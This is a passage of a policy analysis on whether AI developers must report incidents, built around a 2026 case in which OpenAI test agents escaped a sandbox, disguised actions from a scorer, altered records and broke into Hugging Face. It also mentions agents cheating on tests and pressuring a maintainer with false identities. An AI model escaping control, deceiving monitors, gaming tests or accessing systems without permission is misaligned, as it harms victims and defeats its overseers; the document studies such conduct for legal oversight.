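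All three laws keep the reports confidential by exempting them from public-records requests. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The annual summaries will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. None of the three reporting provisions requires the developer or the agency that receives the report to tell the victim organization about the break-in.

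### The Hugging Face attack and the four categories

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examined whether the attack met this definition. They concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the duty to report was arguable at best.

They quickly ruled out the first three categories, which all require actual harm. There were no reports of anyone being hurt, and Hugging Face's losses were far below a billion dollars. The first category also requires someone to have tampered with or copied a frontier model's parameters, but the agents took credentials, code and datasets.

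That leaves the fourth category, which requires no injury but has three elements that must all be present.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first element, deception, might be present because the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

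The disguised actions and altered records that outside investigators found in August strengthen the case for deception but don't settle it. The disguises were meant for the test's automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The escape itself doesn't clearly qualify as deception either, because the agents got out of the sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, which can defeat a control without deceiving anyone.

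The second element is that the incident must not happen during a test designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. OpenAI was running a test, but ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, its designers had not planned for an attack on a real company. This is probably the easiest of the three elements to establish.

The third, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking ability makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but note that most improvements in AI do the same. Because the attack injured no one and did limited financial damage, they consider it too remote from an event that kills dozens of people or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property.

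A regulator would have a better reply to this now than in July. The agents' conduct matches two of the three kinds in the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. The harm was too small to meet the definition, but the fourth category requires evidence of increased risk, so the damage need not be catastrophic. About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which is some evidence of increased risk. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and caused little lasting damage. SB 53 does not define "materially increased", so either reading is possible.

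Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that, under the present definition, a developer must decide whether an incident involved deception or a greater risk to the public before it has to report anything. The developer often cannot tell until it has investigated, and reports are meant to give the authorities the information they need to make that judgment. The developer also makes this decision alone, at least at first. If it decides wrongly, the maximum penalty in California is a million dollars per violation, which is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

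If the attack did qualify, the deadline depends on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, California's 15 days would have ended on 4 August. New York's and Illinois's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, had those laws been in force. But an earlier report may have been due, because the fourth category covers a model subverting its own developer's controls and requires no outside victim. OpenAI staff had seen agents evading those controls around 26 May. If that was a critical safety incident, which depends on the same three uncertain elements, a report was due in California by about 10 June, a month before the attack.

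The other break-ins of 2026 are even less likely to qualify. The Anthropic, Google and Meta models already had internet access by mistake, so they had less need to deceive anyone to get out. There are also no reports of death or injury. In the WorkOS case, a single researcher was running the agent, and these laws impose no duty on a researcher who has not trained a frontier model. The company that trained the underlying model might have to report the incident, but only if it fell into one of the four categories and the company learned of it.

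The definition can also produce odd results. If an agent escaped from a developer's control, switched off a piece of hospital equipment and injured one patient, the developer would have to report this under the third category, even if the hacking was trivial. But an agent that took over the servers of a large technology company might not trigger any duty to report.

### Other duties in the state laws

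SB 53 gives California two further sources of information about internal use. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement is weak because it covers only the assessments a developer makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires a company to report on its risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, the company has an incentive to assess less carefully or not at all.

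A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A company that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report. OpenAI could therefore have violated SB 53 by how it handled the warnings in May and June, even if it had no duty to report the attack in July. Whether it did depends on what its framework required and what its staff did.

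All three laws also let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's reporting rule, if the state has designated that standard as substantially equivalent or stricter. The standard can be a statute or a guidance document. Federal agencies' October guidance is voluntary, but if a state designated it and a developer chose to rely on it, any failure by that developer to follow it would violate state law. New York would still require copies of the incident reports. As Morrison Foerster points out, Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

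### The European duty on model providers

The European Union's AI Act also puts a reporting duty on the developer. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European AI Office "without undue delay". A legal analysis on Mondaq of the Hugging Face attack singles out this provision because it puts a duty on the model's provider, in addition to any duty that other laws place on the victim.

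Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require deception.

The attack on Hugging Face does not obviously fit this definition either. There were no injuries, and Hugging Face did not report any irreversible disruption. The best argument for reporting it is probably that data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the attack could qualify if the agents exposed personal data in breach of data protection rules. Stealing private code and credentials could also count as serious harm to property. Mondaq's analysis leaves the question open because it depends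 on consequences that were still under investigation.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. It is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
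- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer should then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Hugging Face case fits the code better than it fits the Act's definition, because the code explicitly mentions cyberattacks. Counted from 20 July, the five-day deadline would have been 25 July. But a signatory that misses the deadline has broken a voluntary commitment, and the Commission would still have to show that the Act itself required a report.

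OpenAI could also argue that Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, covers its work with the research model behind most of the attack. The exclusion may not cover the whole incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Because of this exclusion, Delangue's point about unreleased models also applies to part of the European law.

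Timing also limited what the Commission could do. According to Mondaq, its powers to enforce the rules on these providers began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have suitable agreements, so American officials could learn about an American company's incident from future reports to the AI Office.

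### Duties that fall on the victim

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to notify its data-protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. The UK has a matching rule. Whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent makes no difference, as Mondaq explains, because a breach is defined by a failure of security and what happened to the data. The definition includes accidents. An organization that does not yet have all the facts can notify the authority first and send the rest in stages.

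The organization that controls the data must report the breach. Hugging Face would have had to notify a European authority if the agents reached personal data covered by the regulation and the breach posed a risk to the people concerned. OpenAI would not have had to do so merely because its agents caused the breach. The victim also faces scrutiny of its own security afterwards, whoever attacked it. The company that knows less about the incident therefore has to report it and faces the greater risk of an investigation under data-protection law.

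A second European law, the NIS2 directive, requires organizations in listed sectors to report significant incidents even when no personal data is involved. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on data breaches. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and some also require a report to a regulator. Federal laws add duties for particular industries, including healthcare and finance. CNA notes that these rules also apply to AI companies, but only when they suffer a breach themselves.

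Hugging Face had to report its breach only if the attack exposed data covered by a disclosure law, though Delangue said on CBS that the company had been obliged to tell the authorities and the public. When it published its first account on 16 July, Hugging Face was still working out whether the attack had affected any customer or partner data. It may have disclosed the attack before it knew whether the law required it to, and the law may never have required it.

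A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business.

The rule did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face because both were private companies in July. It does apply to Meta and to Google's parent, Alphabet. But it concerns incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them, so it is a poor fit for a break-in by Meta's model at another company. One failed test is also unlikely to be material to a company of Meta's size.

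The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, would require covered companies in sectors such as energy, healthcare and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty starts only when a final rule from CISA takes effect. Congress wanted that rule by October 2025, and CISA later moved its target to May 2026. The duty would fall on a covered company that suffers an incident. Hugging Face might be covered, depending on its size and the final rule's criteria. OpenAI might have to report the agents' intrusions into its own network, but not their attack on another company's.

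The table compares the duties as they apply to the July attack.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Doubtful; only the fourth category could apply |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Same definition | Not in force; equally doubtful if they had been |
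| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Unclear; depends on the harm and on the exclusion for research |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatory developer | Serious incident, with a deadline for cybersecurity breaches | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GDPR | Organization controlling the data | Breach of personal data that poses a risk to people | Possibly for Hugging Face; not for OpenAI as the source |
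| NIS2 | Organization in a listed sector | Significant incident | Only if Hugging Face is within its scope |
| US state breach laws | Company that suffers the breach | Exposure of specified personal information | Possibly for Hugging Face; not for OpenAI as the source |
| SEC rule | Public company | Material cybersecurity incident | No; both companies were private |
| CIRCIA | Covered critical-infrastructure company | Substantial cyber incident, once a final rule is in effect | Possibly for Hugging Face under such a rule; not for OpenAI as the source |

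### Investigations in place of reports

Authorities can demand information even where no law requires a company to volunteer it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state is looking beyond the July attack, at other cybersecurity incidents connected with OpenAI and at the risks its models pose. Bonta said developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including "during model testing and development".

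OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. A spokesman added that the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena requires a company to hand over information but is not a finding that it broke the law, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out. Florida's attorney general has gone further by asking a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it.

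Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include concealing known security weaknesses or making claims about safeguards that turned out to be wrong. The agency can therefore examine what a developer knew without first proving that the developer should have reported an incident.

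Congressional committees can ask questions too, as the Joint Economic Committee did when it wrote to Delangue about image tools on Hugging Face's site. The recipient of such a letter doesn't have to answer unless the committee issues a subpoena.

Criminal investigators have strong powers to obtain evidence, but criminal law is hard to apply to AI agents. CNA reports that the US Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and computer-crime laws by arguing that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime. In Britain, the basic hacking offense requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorized. According to Mondaq's analysis, this probably doesn't cover an operator who had no idea that the agent would attack anyone.

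Lawsuits are another way to obtain records. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that both the developer of a rogue agent and the company it breached may be liable. It advises companies to preserve the agent's prompts, permissions, logs and messages to other agents, because all of these may become evidence. But a victim can sue the developer only after finding out whose agent it was.

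An investigation can uncover much more than a statutory report must disclose. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders needed to know about the attack, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether there had been earlier incidents. The brief report that SB 53 requires could have left all of this out. OpenAI answered many of the questions voluntarily in August. Investigators can subpoena the documents behind those answers, including any about the warnings in May and June.

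The drawback is that investigators have to know where to look. Arnold and Llerena observe that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. California opened its formal investigation after OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers and published a long technical report about them. A developer that discovers a similar break-in and keeps quiet is unlikely to receive a subpoena about it if the victim has noticed nothing.

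## What would a compulsory disclosure rule require?

A compulsory rule would require a developer to disclose a break-in that nobody else has noticed. Congress has not passed one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that no federal law specified what counts as an AI incident, how a company should report it, how long an investigation should take or who should conduct it.

Several members of Congress have proposed disclosure rules, which differ on what a company must report, how fast, to whom, and what the authorities may do with the report.

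### The proposals and their status in December 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) deals only with reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9477, on 25 June, nearly four weeks before OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Moran said the government should have "the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful system goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists that referral as its latest step and Moran as its only sponsor.

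The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is much broader, combining incident reporting with audits and a power to issue emergency orders. California Republican Jay Obernolte wrote it with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, and its text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November.

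The November 2026 midterm elections changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

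The revision would also leave more state law in force. The July text would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the text targets. The revision would override only state laws that are less strict. California's reporting rule might still be overridden, since its deadline is longer and its threshold higher than those in the July text.

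Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat whom the National Law Review expects to chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, published a policy framework on 7 October. It is an outline that leaves many details open. The National Law Review also reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore this request, but they may be less inclined to do so once Democrats gain subpoena power in January.

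None of these proposals was law in December, and the two House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. In the National Law Review's view, the 60-vote rule favors bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act, though Trahan's version might no longer be bipartisan.

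The table compares the proposals, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A dash marks a point that published summaries leave open.

| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | Cantwell's framework | House Democrats' request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Bill in committee | Bill under revision | Policy outline | Request without legal force |
| **Trigger** | Attempts to evade control, threats to model parameters, dangerous capabilities, near misses | Critical safety incident | Dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards, loss of control over agents | Misalignment and safety incidents |
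| **Harm needed?** | No | For one of four categories | Apparently not | — |
| **Deadline** | 7 days at most | 72 hours; 24 hours to police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Prompt | 48 hours |
| **Recipient** | Commerce Department, which informs ten congressional leaders | New Commerce office; state attorneys general who opt in | — | Congress |
| **What the public learns** | Nothing automatically | Anonymized annual summary from 2028 | — | — |
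| **Protection** | Limits on using the report against the developer | Confidential handling | No retaliation against employees who report | — |

### What triggers a report

Moran's bill would require a developer to report behavior showing that a model is trying to evade human oversight, get around safeguards, resist being shut down or obtain access it was not given, even if the attempt fails. The bill exempts behavior that appears only because a test was designed to produce it, provided that the model is not in public use and the behavior does not suggest that the model would act the same way in public use.

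The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, since ExploitGym was not meant to elicit attacks on real companies and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Unlike the state laws, the rule would not require anyone to show that the agents deceived OpenAI or that the risk of a catastrophe had risen.

The bill also covers events that few people would call incidents. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters, or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success. It must also report certain model capabilities, such as greatly speeding up attacks on critical infrastructure, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research without prompting. Near misses count if serious harm was likely and only luck or an outsider's actions prevented it, so a developer could not avoid reporting just because the victim's security team stopped the agents in time.

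Such a broad trigger could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a developer may run tens of thousands of agents on a single benchmark. If each attempt to get around a safeguard required its own report, Commerce would receive far more than it could read. The bill leaves this problem to Commerce, which would have 180 days to decide which models the law covers, and would have to keep its rules clear and avoid unnecessary burdens.

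The FRONTIER Act keeps the state laws' four categories of "critical safety incident" but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters or any loss of control of the model would count. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four categories therefore require no harm.

The bill does not define "loss of control". OpenAI's agents left their sandbox, coordinated in secret and attacked a company for days before OpenAI knew, which sounds like a loss of control. OpenAI could reply that it was able to shut the test down as soon as it decided to. A company might take either view in good faith, and the duty to report the July attack would depend on which one was right.

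The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" to the language of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents it covers.

Arnold and Llerena would choose which events must be reported based on what the government could learn from them. They suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that show a safeguard has failed. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. They would keep this broad duty light and save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. Regulators could also drop a type of event from the list once they understood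 it well.

This would easily have covered the July attack. But it brings back some of the problem Arnold and Llerena found in the state laws, because a developer would have to judge whether an event was unexpected or revealing before knowing whether to report it.

A simpler test for break-ins would be whether an agent accessed a computer system without the permission of whoever controls it. A company can usually answer this within a day or two of finding the evidence. The test would cover the Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google cases without any argument about deception. If it applied only to outside systems, it would miss the warnings inside OpenAI's network in May and June. A legislature that wanted to cover those as well would need a second trigger for sandbox escapes.

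### When the clock starts

Each deadline runs from the developer's knowledge of the incident. Moran's seven days begin when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief. The second wording is probably harder to evade, because a company that had the facts could not gain time by delaying its conclusion that a reportable incident had happened.

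This deadline is considerably shorter than the one in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, which allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The change matters only after a developer has noticed an incident. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that ten House members complained in September about how long OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face attack. Under any of the proposed deadlines, a developer with poor monitoring would have longer after an attack to report it than one with good monitoring.

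Regular reporting could reduce this advantage. In August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed agent had gone outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). If a law required companies to answer that question every quarter, they would have to search their records even when they had received no alert. Arnold and Llerena also favor periodic reports, partly to relieve the pressure to rush assessments just before a release.

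### Who receives the report

Under Moran's bill, reports go to the Commerce Department, which may share them with other agencies, including law enforcement and intelligence. If a report shows an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce has 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. It has 30 days to inform them of a supplemental report. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for informing them of a first report that shows no such risk, which may be a drafting mistake.

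The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports. It would also let members of the public submit reports confidentially. This would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, because the victim had evidence of an autonomous attack several days before the developer knew. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose which reports from the public to read.

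If a developer's agent breaks into an organization's systems, neither House bill requires the developer to tell that organization. This is a serious omission because some victims, such as the Indian organizations, do not notice a break-in themselves. Commerce could warn them, but only after reading the report and deciding to act. Requiring the developer to notify victims directly would place little burden on the developer and let victims cancel stolen credentials sooner.

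Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are of little use unless they reach people who can act on them. They would let governments tell other potentially exposed companies about software flaws and share selected information with close allies. Cantwell's framework also calls for sharing information about serious incidents with allies, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. She would add an emergency line to Beijing, modeled on the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow.

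### What agent traces would show

A short report may be enough to warn people about an attack, but it usually won't explain why the agent attacked. Delangue expects agent traces to show whether the cause was a human mistake, a fault in the surrounding system, or a mistake by the AI.

In the July attack, OpenAI had turned off its filters, the package store had a flaw, and the agents knowingly went outside their task. A trace could help with each of these problems because it contains the agent's instructions, the replies it received from other software and its reasoning between steps.

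Casar's letter describes a case in which the instructions would have been especially useful. The testing firm Irregular had told a model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration and a security flaw let the model get online. Investigators who had only the list of websites the model contacted might conclude that it had set out to escape. The instructions would show that the testers were wrong about their own setup.

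Some human mistakes don't appear in an agent's trace. The on-call staff's decision on 27 June would be recorded in staff messages and incident logs, so if a law required only traces, the authorities would learn a lot about the agents but relatively little about the company. In his letter, Casar asked for both kinds of evidence, including any internal or external warnings that OpenAI had received.

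Traces can also be misleading, because some of the agents in the July attack disguised their actions. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the ten House members cited this finding when they argued against relying on "self-selected public reporting". Investigators would therefore need to compare a trace with records the agent could not alter, such as network logs kept on a separate machine.

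### What agent traces could expose

Publishing a complete trace could cause new harm. Its parts are sensitive for different reasons, and some stay sensitive much longer than others.

- **Credentials.** Anyone who read the Hugging Face credentials on the July agents' message board could have used them, but they became harmless once Hugging Face canceled them.
- **Attack methods.** A trace of a successful break-in may amount to working instructions for another. Publication should at least wait until the software's maker has fixed the flaw and its customers have had time to update. Casar's letter asked OpenAI whether it had reported the flaws its models found, and whether other users were still exposed.
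- **Personal data.** If an agent reads customer or government records, their contents may end up in its trace. There is seldom a good reason to publish these at any time.
- **Trade secrets.** A trace may reveal a developer's private instructions and the reasoning of an unreleased model, which competitors could use to train their own. A regulator can examine this material without publishing it.

The case for making traces compulsory is therefore much stronger for confidential reports than for public ones. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to publish its logs, and 23 members complained in a similar letter that Anthropic had not released its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. But the letter to OpenAI let the company either provide the agents' reasoning traces or describe in detail what they showed, including whether the agents had considered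 hiding their activity or avoiding shutdown.

Neither House bill explicitly requires reports to include agent traces. Moran's bill would require a detailed description of the incident, the date of discovery, and any known weakness, failed safeguard or other relevant cause. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same few details as the state laws. Both bills would let Commerce require more by regulation, so it could add traces later.

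No one can examine a trace unless the developer keeps it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve forensic records, including model parameters and automatically collected activity data, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Such a preservation rule would fit easily into either reporting bill. It could matter more than the reporting deadline, because investigators can make up for a late report but not for deleted evidence.

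### Protection for companies and employees

Moran's bill gives companies strong reasons to be candid. The report would be exempt from public-records requests, and submitting it would not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government could use its contents to regulate or take enforcement action against the developer.

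These protections have limits. Agencies could still use a report to respond to a danger or to check that the developer had obeyed the reporting law. Prosecutors and victims could still bring a case with evidence from elsewhere. The evidence rule covers only the report and material created solely to prepare it, so the original traces and staff messages should remain available to them. A developer that broke the law would face a penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

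The ban on using reports to regulate is harder to defend. Suppose a report showed that a company's sandbox had failed for the third time. Commerce could act to prevent an immediate risk, but the company might challenge any lasting requirement that relied on its report. Officials would then have to collect the same facts in another way.

The reporting provisions of the FRONTIER Act contain no such ban. They provide for confidential handling, limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and set a penalty of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue a developer that failed to file them. Companies might write more guarded reports as a result, especially if Congress also passed one of the bills that would make developers liable for hacking by their agents.

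An employee may know about an incident that the company would rather not report. Cantwell's framework would protect such employees from retaliation, according to IANS. This protection seems important for a rule that depends on what a developer knows, because an outsider can rarely prove when the developer learned of an incident.

### Reporting in stages

A law can avoid much of the conflict between speed, detail and secrecy by requiring different information at different times. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with stopping an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details once the incident is over or officials ask for them. Moran's bill takes a similar approach, with an early report that may be incomplete and supplements as more facts emerge.

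The first notice could be short. It would need to state which systems the agent entered, whether it might still be active and which credentials the victim should cancel. The victim should get this information at the same time as the authority, since the victim can use it immediately.

The full confidential report could follow some weeks later, with the traces available on request. Arnold and Llerena want answers to questions such as what incentives the task gave the agents, how the agents' safeguards differed from those of public models, how quickly the company told those affected, and when and with what new safeguards it plans to resume testing. They would also give agencies the power to investigate further, because officials can't predict every question before an incident.

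Neither House bill requires a public account of an individual incident, but the FRONTIER Act's rules for other publications are a useful model. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but must explain each type of removal, keep the original for five years and send Commerce an unredacted copy. Similar rules for incidents would let officials check whether the public version described the incident fairly.

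Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, recommended a voluntary reporting hub that might let companies learn from one another without publicity. It would be run by NIST, which sets standards but does not punish companies. Contributors that let the hub share redacted, anonymous versions of their reports would get access to other contributors' reports. *Message Incoming* estimated the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. The hub would only partly meet Delangue's wish for everyone to learn from these attacks, because researchers and small companies outside the exchange would see less.

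### The deadlines applied to two cases

The Hugging Face attack and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal show when a deadline would have made a difference. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day. It learned of the Medicare break-in in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. The exact date in August is not available, so the table gives the earliest and latest possible deadlines for the Medicare break-in. It assumes that each rule was in force and covered the incident. The third column counts from the monitoring alert of 27 June instead.

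| Rule | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Hugging Face, from 27 June | Medicare | Was 10 September in time for Medicare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' request (48 hours) | 22 July | 29 June | 3 August to 2 September | No |
| FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | 23 July | 30 June | 4 August to 3 September | No |
| Moran's bill (7 days) | 27 July | 4 July | 8 August to 7 September | No |
| California's rule (15 days) | 4 August | 12 July | 16 August to 15 September | Only if OpenAI learned of it on or after 26 August |

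Counted from 20 July, every deadline fell after OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had used all seven days allowed by Moran's bill and Commerce had taken another 48 hours, congressional leaders would have received official notice on 29 July, eight days after the announcement.

The content of the disclosure would have changed more. OpenAI did not disclose the May and June warnings until its August report, 37 days after 20 July. Moran's bill would have required the first report to include the date of discovery and any known safeguard failures, and OpenAI would have had to supplement it as it learned more. But a minimal report under the FRONTIER Act could have contained less than OpenAI told the public voluntarily.

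Counting from the June date instead, OpenAI would probably have had to report the agents' activity by 4 July under Moran's trigger, which covers attempts to get around safeguards. That was a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The FRONTIER Act might have required a report by 30 June, if moving through the network counted as a loss of control. California's 15 days would have ended during the attack. An early report would not necessarily have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own staff had looked at the same evidence and let the run continue, but it would have given someone outside the company a chance to disagree.

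In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, which would have missed the deadline in all three federal proposals. But the two House bills direct reports to Washington, so neither would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

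## Does compulsory reporting reduce harm?

An incident report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. California's reporting rule for frontier developers is less than a year old, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. The closest comparison is with US laws that require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. Those laws probably reduced identity theft by a few percent in their early years, but researchers disagree about whether the effect lasted.

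### How a report could prevent harm

Compulsory reporting can reduce harm most quickly by warning people who are in danger. In July the agents shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials, which Hugging Face could have canceled if it had known about them. Such a warning needs little detail, but it has to arrive while the danger lasts and reach someone who can act on it. Organizations do seem to respond to warnings. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) reports that a CISA program has warned more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems since 2022 and led to the repair of over 3 million vulnerabilities. The figure doesn't show how many of these the organizations would have fixed anyway.

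A report can also help other developers find the same mistake in their own systems. Google, Meta and Anthropic each traced break-ins to a test environment that someone had accidentally left connected to the internet. If the first company to discover this mistake had described it promptly, the other two would have had a reason to check their own tests. This works only if the report explains the cause and reaches engineers at competing companies.

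Near misses can teach the same lessons with less harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes one from the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute published an account on 4 August and had described its new safeguards by 1 October, so other testers could look for the same weaknesses without first having an incident of their own.

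Regulators need reports because developers know much more about what goes wrong. Reports could show whether existing powers are enough and which rules would help, but only if companies report comparable facts and the agency has people who can interpret them. Companies may also use lawyers to keep facts from the regulator. *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) gives the example of Capital One, a bank that lost data on more than 100 million customers in 2019. It hired a law firm, which hired the technical investigators, so the bank could claim legal privilege over their reports and withhold them from regulators.

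Disclosure may also make carelessness expensive if customers leave, investors sell or courts award damages. Only this one of the four benefits depends on the report hurting the company that makes it. It therefore conflicts with the others, because a company that expects to suffer for reporting has a reason to say as little as possible.

### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and 44 other states had followed by the end of 2009. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different starting dates to estimate the laws' effect. Using identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they tested whether reports fell in states that had just adopted a law, relative to states that had not.

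According to the working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues divided the eight years into half-year periods, giving 800 observations for the 50 states. Their statistical model controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country at once. It also adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and related laws, such as those that let people freeze their credit reports.

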